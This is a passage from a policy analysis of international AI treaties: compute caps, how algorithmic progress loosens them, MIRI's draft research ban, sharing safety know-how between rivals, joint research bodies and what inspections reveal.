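This gives little reassurance about a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a permitted run would be large enough to benefit from every improvement the study measured. The study's small runs use about a hundred-millionth of that amount, and the budget at which methods had become thousands of times more efficient is nearly 80 times smaller than the cap. The finding would help more with future inventions, because a method that saves compute only above 10²⁴ FLOP is useless to anyone who stays below it.

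Small models have also improved quickly by other means. The MIRI researcher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. Part of the improvement came from reasoning, and the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers. But the two base models, before training in reasoning or following instructions, were also close in ability. The MIT study of 809 language models likewise found that methods matter more for small, cheap models than for the leading ones.

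These results don't necessarily conflict. Gundlach and colleagues measured how efficiently a model learns to predict text with methods available up to 2023. They ran no experiments on better data and left out reasoning and other post-training methods, all of which the Qwen comparison includes. A small developer may therefore gain little from a new network design but a great deal from data and techniques that larger developers have already paid for. A cap would leave that data and those techniques available, so it would be risky to base a treaty on the assumption that algorithms improve slowly below the limit.

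### More developers and stronger models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Both happen at once, so a small company may reach last year's best performance while the leaders move further ahead.

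Cheaper hardware adds to both. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years. With a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall over two years by a factor of

6² × 2 = 72.

As chips get cheaper, more states and companies could afford a secret training run above a cap set in FLOP, although the cap still allows the same amount of computation.

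Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors and to spread later. The delay gives governments time to prepare, for example by using the leading models to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. If a cap stops everyone from training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and several developers have similar methods, they may all reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, leaving governments without the warning they would have had from seeing it in an earlier model. The cap narrows the leader's advantage but does not remove it, because a well-equipped developer can still get ahead by running more experiments and finding better methods.

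How much the leader's advantage matters depends on the danger. The leader can stay ahead on open-ended tasks, but Fogelson and colleagues showed that followers eventually catch up on any test with a maximum score. If a treaty is meant to keep a fixed ability out of terrorists' hands, the leader's advantage therefore offers little protection, because a small training run will eventually be enough to produce that ability.

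Some specialised systems never needed a large training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that the protein model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the example cap. They worry that similar tools could help design biological weapons. A treaty that relied on compute alone would not cover such tools, even from the start.

### How secrecy hides the right limit

To choose a cap, a treaty body needs to know what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Inspectors may be able to verify C, the compute a developer uses, but A(t) depends on methods that companies increasingly conceal. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say this makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how efficiently the leading companies use compute.

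Suppose the treaty body studies public models and concludes that 10²⁴ FLOP is a safe limit, but one laboratory has secret methods that are five times as efficient. That laboratory's largest permitted run could match a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with public methods. If the body discovered this and lowered the limit to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, it would hold that laboratory to the intended level but all the others to a fifth of it. The other laboratories would object, and the secret methods might still leak and make the lower limit necessary for everyone.

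The laboratory has reason to stay silent, because disclosure could help its rivals and lead the treaty body to lower the computing limit. Its government may support it for the same reasons. The body would have to rely on public estimates of progress, which lack the same information. The MIRI researcher left out many proprietary models because nobody outside the companies has good figures for their training compute. The researcher's main critic would usually expect that omission to make progress look slower than it is.

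A treaty body could account for hidden methods by setting the cap lower than public evidence suggests. But it would have to guess how much lower, and states would be bargaining over a number that only some of them could check.

### Ways to keep the limit up to date

The simplest remedy is a cap that falls every year on a fixed schedule. It needs no new negotiation, but it commits the parties to an assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If the treaty assumes a sixfold yearly gain and the true rate is 16-fold, the effective limit will be (16 ÷ 6)² ≈ 7 times too loose after two years. If the true rate is threefold, the limit will be four times too strict and will have blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

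A falling cap also brings more computers under the treaty. Scher and Thiergart already think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, because developers can spread one training run across many sites. Barnett and Scher list which compute to monitor after a halt as an open research question. At the faster rates in the table, a cap that held capability constant would soon cover equipment found in ordinary offices and universities. Lowering the cap also does nothing about models that developers trained legally under the old one.

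Capability triggers avoid the need to estimate A(t). Evaluators test finished models, and a restriction applies once a model can do something specified in the treaty, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Scher and Thiergart describe three difficulties: evaluators need to know that they have the real model, both sides need protection against theft during the test, and the tests have to measure what they are meant to measure. The last is a serious problem while the science of evaluation is young. Tests of finished models also come late. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model is still informative, but it doesn't give any warning.

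Capability tests may be more useful for deciding when to revise a compute cap. If models trained just below the limit pass tests that the parties had expected only much larger models to pass, the cap is too high, whatever the reason. The parties could see this without learning anyone's methods, as long as developers submitted their best models.

The third option is to review the cap at agreed intervals. Daley recommends short, revisable cycles of joint testing by government agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. If the parties can tolerate a fourfold loosening between reviews, they need one every

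ln 4 ÷ ln g years,

or about every 15 months at a threefold yearly gain, nine months at sixfold, six months at 16-fold and four months at 60-fold. Governments would find even the slower schedules demanding. Each review would also reopen the political argument, and Daley expects opponents of an agreement to present some of their objections as technical requirements. If a review ended in deadlock, the old cap would remain and grow looser. A treaty could prevent this by letting the cap fall automatically unless the parties agreed on another figure.

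A fourth remedy is to count more kinds of compute. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but say that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so a cap on pre-training alone would miss a large gain. The parties could define the limit as

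compute counted = pre-training + post-training + compute used to generate training data.

This would stop a developer from moving work out of pre-training to stay within the limit. It would work less well for distillation, because a developer who downloads a finished open-weight model uses none of its own compute to train it.

Inference is harder to include in the cap. Companies use large numbers of chips to serve ordinary customers, but each answer uses very little compute. A limit on total inference would restrict harmless services, while a limit on each answer would be easy to avoid by dividing a task into parts. When the parties review the cap, they could at least test models with a lot of inference compute so that they don't underestimate what a permitted model can do.

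All of these remedies still require an estimate of how fast algorithms will improve, but the accuracy of the initial estimate matters less if the cap falls by default and can be corrected through regular tests.

### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

Some people reply that a limit on compute would also slow the discovery of better methods, so A(t) would grow more slowly once the treaty was in force. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a forum post, argues that researchers could not have made most past discoveries without cheap computing for trial and error. In this view, published papers give neat explanations but leave out the long series of experiments behind them. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method may look unimpressive in a small experiment and show its value only in a large one. A laboratory that can't run the large experiment may never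 learn that the method works.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong partly because it was based on work with small models. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that steadily growing compute, more than the passage of time, may explain much of the apparent progress in algorithms.

But a cap on individual runs still allows a great deal of research. A laboratory could carry out a hundred experiments of 10²² FLOP without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and a limit on single runs would not stop it from carrying out ten thousand. The transformer, the most important scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues studied, was already an obvious success at small scale, so a treaty with the example cap would not have prevented its discovery. They cite an estimate that it was 20 to 50 times as efficient as the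 LSTM at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that cap.

The reply is more convincing for a treaty that limits each laboratory's total compute, or sets a cap too low for useful experiments. Even then, developers would have the methods that others had found before the treaty, and those would keep spreading for some time.

Suppose the limit halves the pace of progress, so that developers need two years to make the gains they used to make in one. Algorithms that had been improving sixfold a year would then loosen the limit sixfold over two years instead of 36-fold, and those that had been improving 16-fold a year would loosen it 16-fold instead of 256-fold. The parties would have more time between revisions, but they would still have to revise the limit unless they also restricted research on algorithms.

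## Treaties that restrict or share algorithmic research

A treaty that restricts algorithmic research has to define what is forbidden, and someone has to check whether anyone is doing it. MIRI published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. Other proposals would have rivals share some know-how or leave the most dangerous research to a joint body.

### What MIRI's draft forbids

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft defines it as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Since better methods could still raise capability under these limits, Article VIII also restricts four kinds of research:

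- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to get there
- ways of spreading training across many small sites, or of otherwise evading the compute limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

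The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other states could later join. A technical body under the council would have a research controls division, with a representative from every member state. The division would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor and let the division review, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could do. The head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

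Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Each government would also set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite the American law on nuclear secrets and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as precedents. The 1951 act lets US agencies forbid inventors from disclosing or even using their own inventions. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

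Under the reporting rule, reports of accidental discoveries go to the research controls division. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives that bears on compliance to the US and Chinese governments, without filtering. If an American researcher stumbled on a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, the Chinese government would probably learn of it, and the US government would probably learn of a similar discovery in China. Neither government would gain a secret lead, but both would have a method that the treaty is meant to suppress.

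### How inspectors would check a research ban

Scher and colleagues rely on several partial checks, starting with the researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

They think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They extrapolated the larger figure from the contributor lists of six model reports, which total 2,708 names. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban that had to cover everyone who might have a good idea would be much harder to police than one aimed at today's leading laboratories.

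A researcher's own government may observe the interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but it also makes researchers unlikely to reveal a secret state programme in an interview. The draft therefore gives whistleblowers a confidential way to report, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and promises asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to defect.

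Inspectors would also look for forbidden methods in the training code. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve each run before it began. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Finally, the draft requires owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to move them to monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.) MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 of them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier calculations, an unmonitored cluster of the maximum size would need

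10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

to reach the forbidden level. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to secretly training a large model, but it hardly affects the discovery of new methods. The transformer already showed a large advantage at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one such chip can perform in seven hours. Researchers could develop a forbidden method on a few legal chips, and inspectors would have a chance to see it only if someone later used it in a monitored run.

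A member that suspected another could request a short-notice "challenge inspection", and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But the Council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues take as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A refusal would still raise suspicion, and both governments would keep using their own satellites and spies. The draft allows sanctions against a violator and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI facilities.

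### Objections to banning research

The most obvious difficulty is deciding what the ban covers. Reasonable people will disagree about when an improvement is "significant" or a saving in compute "dramatic". Scher and colleagues leave these decisions to the research controls division and compare it to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides what counts as a nuclear secret in the United States.

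That comparison works better for settled science than for new ideas. Google's researchers introduced the transformer for machine translation, which looks like a permitted application, and it later became the basis of general-purpose AI. A committee judging the project by its purpose would probably have approved it. The draft is also unclear about methods that improve a model's answers without further training. Article VIII's list mentions only training methods, but the accompanying notes say the ban should cover inference too.

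Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models both better behaved and much more useful. A strict ban could stop such work, while a loose one would let developers present capability research as safety research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers this one of the hardest parts of restraining AI, because slowing down is meant to give safety researchers more time.

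Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue it is necessary here because methods improve steadily, other kinds of AI may need far less compute, and a single invention can bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They also note that biologists voluntarily gave up certain experiments with recombinant DNA after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

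Critics may also fear that a government with the power to track researchers and forbid publications will abuse it. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, worries that international restraint could concentrate power and give up ground to authoritarian states. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This supports some kind of halt, but it doesn't show that adding a research ban to a limit on compute would justify the loss of freedom. To show that, they need their argument about the pace of algorithmic progress.

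They say less about small groups, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative kind of AI without foreign intelligence services noticing. They argue that the law would deter most people, whistleblowers might expose some of the others, and verification would have to improve over time. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret programme with many researchers and chips.

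AI systems that can do research would make small programmes harder to detect, because a government would need fewer people who might reveal the work. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought running existing models didn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They say a treaty would also have to control the running of models once AI could automate much of its own development.

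How strongly a government is tempted to cheat depends on what its leaders believe. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example with two countries:

| Who rushes to build superintelligence | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| Your country builds it first | 50% |
| The rival builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

A country has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which a larger share of world power may not justify. Under these assumptions, mutual restraint can be stable even without enforcement. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, a leader who thinks the risk is negligible lacks this reason to hold back. The treaty would therefore depend most on verification when one side's leaders didn't fear that risk.

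### Which know-how rivals can share

Rivals can also cooperate on know-how that makes AI safer, without banning anything. Researchers already do this. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 American safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for projects that governments could support without helping a rival too much. They ask whether a project would

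- advance AI capabilities in general,
- help the rival more than the state that shares,
- reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or
- give a participant the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these tests to four areas of work.

| Area | Difficulty of cooperation | Main reason | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Lower | They can confirm a claim without revealing anything new about the model | Partners may learn about each other's chips or plant a backdoor |
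| Protocols and good practice | Lower | They mostly record what both sides already know | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Higher | Computers and software for safety research can also advance capabilities | A partner may misuse or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Higher | Tests of dangerous abilities may draw on secret knowledge | Ways of getting a model's best performance also improve the model |

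Sharing even a small detail of an evaluation method can transfer a capability. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators try to get the best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved many models' results. Evaluators who shared that instruction with a rival would improve the rival's models as well as its tests. A difficult test for a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for someone trying to build a model with that skill.

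Protocols are easier to share because states can agree on a standard while keeping secret how they meet it. Governments could, for example, agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how well a developer should protect its weights, without describing anyone's security system. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with international standards for cryptography, which many countries helped to write while keeping their own implementations secure.

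Bucknall and colleagues reached these ratings by reasoning through each area, and nobody has measured how much know-how past projects leaked. They don't compare how useful the areas would be, and they don't want governments to avoid the two harder ones. Testing a model for false or biased answers, for instance, requires no military secrets. Judging by their ratings, the alert channel Scott Bessent described in November should be easier for the United States and China to set up than the exchange of testing methods he announced with it.

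### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Bucknall and colleagues' main historical example of sharing safety know-how with a rival is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. Its reason was selfish, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that killed Americans. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

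Such a lock still protects the bomb after others learn how it works, because they need the code. The lock also doesn't make the bomb more powerful. Later American locks were more closely integrated with the weapon, so explaining them in detail would have revealed more about its design.

Cooperation was more difficult with Pakistan. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but, according to press reports, withheld these locks for legal reasons. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. With know-how like this, a state may be more willing to accept a description it can use to build its own version than a finished device. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that partners could develop AI verification tools openly and pay outsiders to look for backdoors.

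Some AI safety methods resemble the early locks. A state could explain how it approves a model for release without describing how developers trained it. Methods that change the model itself, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are less suitable for sharing because the same know-how also makes the model more capable.

### Giving dangerous research to a joint body

In 1946 a group of American officials, scientists and businessmen proposed putting the most dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, strongly influenced the plan.

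The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 considered leaving nuclear plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but concluded that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied only on inspection and other "police-like methods". The same plants could make material for reactors or for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. States would also remain rivals, each afraid that another was preparing to break the agreement. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they inspected and might not recognise a new danger.

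The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants and do its own research, including on weapons. States could still use less dangerous materials under licence. A state that mined uranium or built its own separation plant would be in violation, whatever reason it gave.

Secrecy under the plan would have been temporary. The United States would have disclosed what it knew in stages, and once the plan was fully working, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy", according to the report. The plan was meant to provide safety through control of uranium and plants. It would also have spread the plants among several countries, so that if a state seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones.

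In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, presented a revised version of the plan with punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and American bombs destroyed first, and the negotiations failed.

Some people now propose joint bodies for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work. Miles Brundage has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, a civilian project in which countries and companies would pool their resources. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more modest option, a shared computing cluster for safety research. They mention that ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule,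 so cooperation on this scale can be slow.

Several arguments from 1946 apply to a body like MAGIC. Any large training run outside the body would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. Talented researchers might prefer doing research for the body to a career in inspection. The body would also know how efficient its own best methods were, which would help it choose a compute limit for everyone else.

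Secrets held by a joint AI consortium and its staff would pose a harder problem. The Atomic Development Authority could have safely published its knowledge because it would have controlled the uranium. AI chips are already in use around the world, so the consortium would have to keep its best methods secret. But a project that gave American and Chinese scientists equal access could not meet RAND's strictest security level, which relies on clearance from a single government.

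A member that left a joint project would keep its scientists' knowledge. MIRI's draft doesn't create a joint project, but it shows what withdrawal rules might look like. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures, such as placing data centres in third countries or installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. All of these measures remove the means to use a method, because no one can take back the knowledge of it.

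### If the know-how leaks

The three arrangements would cope differently with a leak.

| Arrangement | Who holds the know-how | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Research ban | People who already have it, and the two governments that receive reports of new discoveries | The limits on chips still apply but may have to become stricter |
| Selective sharing | Everyone who takes part | The arrangement still works, if participants chose what to share carefully |
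| Joint research | The joint body and its staff | Anyone with enough chips can use its methods |

A leak does the least damage to selective sharing because participants can treat whatever they share as if they had published it. But selective sharing doesn't limit anyone's AI, so it can't replace the other two approaches for governments that want a halt.

A research ban can still work after a small leak. Suppose a forbidden method as valuable as the transformer became public and cut the compute needed about sevenfold. To restore the original protection, the treaty body would have to lower the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about two. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but inspectors would then have to find and monitor many more small clusters. After another leak of the same size, even a single H100 would be above the limit.

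Joint research would suffer most from a leak, because the joint body would keep producing the kind of methods a ban is meant to prevent. A leak could give an outsider several years of the body's work at once, and the body would have to rely on chip controls to stop anyone from using that work. It could reduce the danger by limiting itself to safety research with methods that are already public, though it would then know less about what a secret rival might achieve.

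## Why inspection can give secrets away

Inspectors who can find out whether a laboratory is cheating will usually learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it does not explain why states that want to prove their honesty so often refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like.

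### Enough openness, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm secretly while another watches it. If the second state can't tell whether the first is arming, it may arm too or attack, which leaves both worse off. A deal lets them avoid this, and the benefit can reward the first state for not arming.

The deal has to reveal cheating often enough to deter it. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret when

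(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the saving from the deal, which the cheater can lose if its cheating is discovered. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the attempt.

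With the invented values S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 10%, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of unfinished attempts in each period. If the chance of quick success rises to 15%, it has to catch 76%. Better training methods have a similar effect, because a hidden run that takes weeks instead of months leaves less time to notice it.

The deal also has to be safe for the inspected state. Suppose that monitoring that catches more than 60% of attempts to cheat would tell the inspecting state so much about its rival that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. The two states could still limit the slower weapon with monitoring that catches between 44% and 60% of attempts, but no level of monitoring would satisfy both states for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, in their model a deal is always possible, however tempting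 it is to cheat.

The trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian equipment. It is also worse when the host state is secretive or keeps other secrets at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs a few large, slow plants, while weapons work could take place at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. Very large AI training runs differ in a similar way from research on methods, which needs only a few chips.

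Their evidence comes from the Cold War, the years between the world wars, and Iraq in the 1990s. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no banned weapons left, because it feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Such cases show that leaders worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that it alone prevented agreement. In a later book, Vaynman herself stresses domestic politics, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible.

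AI methods also differ from most of the secrets in these cases because they are useful immediately. A state whose inspectors learn a training method can try it in its own data centres, and the host may never find out. Knowing where a rival's army is weak, by contrast, helps mainly if there is a war, and the rival may have corrected the weakness by then.

### Where AI data centres fit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is mild for some technologies and severe for others. Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, so the paper compares technologies on two more precise properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert the civilian version to military use. The second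 is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to see secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

They applied both questions to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
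| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Inspectors there need to see a lot, but showing it would expose too many of the host's secrets. Of the five cases in this corner, only biotechnology led to an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system.

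Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". But AI is not among the 24 technologies they tested. They left out anything that only forms part of a weapon or improves one, such as a microprocessor, so their forecast applies the theory to a type of technology they didn't test.

The forecast also concerns limits on military AI. A cap on training compute would apply to everyone, so inspectors wouldn't have to determine whether a run was military. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, so that inspectors wouldn't have to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. A compute cap has the same drawback because it stops useful civilian models along with dangerous ones.

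A large data centre is fairly easy to distinguish from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that outsiders can detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, if nobody tries to hide them. With active concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the smaller of these sites would reach the example cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in

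10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days,

and the larger one in about seven hours. Satellites and spies therefore can't verify such a cap by themselves. States would also need to follow chips from the factory and to cooperate in checking what known chips are doing.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and separate from civilian life, and biotechnology, which is hard to see and mixed in with it. In Vaynman and Volpe's table, the building belongs with warships, but the computation inside it falls in the dead zone.

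A technology's place in the table can change. Early space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but missiles became easy to recognise once the superpowers put them in silos. Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart as the military and commercial uses of satellites multiplied. Governments could make AI easier to inspect by running military work in separate data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) likewise advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Separate sites would cost more, and each side would still need assurance that nobody was training a forbidden model in the military data centres.

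### What an inspector might ask to see

The records that could help an inspector differ greatly in how much else they reveal. This table lists them roughly from least to most revealing.

| Evidence | Question about compliance | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Is there an undeclared data centre, and how big could it be? | Rough computing capacity; targets for an attack |
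| Chip counts | Do the chips match the declaration and the sales records? | The largest run the state could manage; how well it is coping with export controls |
| Utilisation (how busy the chips are) | Do the declared jobs account for the chips' working hours? | When experiments start and fail; how reliable the hardware is |
| Network traffic | Are many chips working together on one model? | How the developer divides a model among chips, and so part of its design |
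| Logs of training runs | How much compute did each run use? | Size of the model, amount of data, settings that worked and settings that failed |
| Test results | Can the model do something the treaty forbids? | How capable the model is, and where it is weak |
| Training data | Does it include forbidden material or the answers of an undeclared model? | Where the data came from and how the developer selected and mixed it |
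| Code | Does the run use a forbidden method? | The method itself, in working form |
| Weights | Is the model that evaluators tested the one the developer trained? | The finished model, and part of how the developer made it |

The order isn't strict. Test results by themselves reveal less about methods than training logs do, but a government may consider its best model's abilities the more sensitive secret. Losing code is worse than losing weights for a developer that fears competition over future models, but the reverse is true if the present model is dangerous. The amount of detail also matters, since a monthly total of chip use gives away much less than a reading every second.

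A rival may already know much of the information described in the first rows. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does the host no harm if foreign intelligence services would have learned the same facts anyway. Exact locations can be an exception, since armed forces may not want anyone to know where all their chips are.

Records that reveal little separately may reveal more together. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it learns from, so

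parameters used per token ≈ training compute ÷ (6 × number of tokens).

Suppose a developer has to report how much compute it used to train a model, to show that it obeyed the cap, and a separate rule makes it report the amount of training data. If it reports 10²⁴ FLOP and ten trillion tokens, anyone can work out that the model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. If the developer also has to publish test results, a rival can compare them with those of its own models of that size and see how much better the developer's methods are. The rival still won't know what those methods are, but it will know that they exist and are worth looking for.

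The treaty determines how far down the table inspectors have to go. Inspectors checking a cap on training compute need chip counts and utilisation, and probably some information from the training logs. To check a limit on what models can do, they need test results and some proof that evaluators tested the right model. To check a ban on certain methods, they need to see the code. Negotiators who try to fix a compute cap by adding capability tests or research bans therefore also make inspections more revealing.

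A research ban is especially difficult to verify because research needs so few chips that the first entries in the table are little help to inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reading scientific publications, as nuclear inspectors do, and interviewing staff, as inspectors may do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Interviews are riskier than reading publications, which are already public, because a staff member could reveal a whole method in one careless answer.

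### What a leaked method costs

A rough calculation shows how much a state risks when an inspector sees one of its methods. If better methods make the whole field three times as efficient every year, a method that doubles efficiency is worth

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months of progress.

The earlier estimate for such a method was only three months of progress, because that rate of progress included growth in computing power. Under a treaty that freezes computing power, developers advance only through better methods, so progress is slower and the same secret represents more months of it.

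The rival's 7.6-month gain is temporary. Suppose it would have had the method four months later anyway, the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. The inspection then gives it at most four extra months of using the method. During that time the rival is 7.6 months further ahead than it would have been without the leak, and afterwards the gain disappears.

This calculation assumes that the rival has the chips and engineers to use the method immediately. If it needs a month to get the method working, it gains only three months of use. The calculation also treats a lag in capability as a lag in methods, and assumes that the rival doesn't use the extra time to make further discoveries, whose benefits would outlast the four months.

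The result changes a good deal under other assumptions:

| Case | Progress the rival gains | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One method that doubles efficiency | 7.6 months | 4 months |
| The same, but the field improves sixfold a year | 4.6 months | 4 months |
| The same as the first, but the rival would have needed 14 months | 7.6 months | 14 months, or until a better method replaces it |
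| Three such methods together | 23 months | 4 months |

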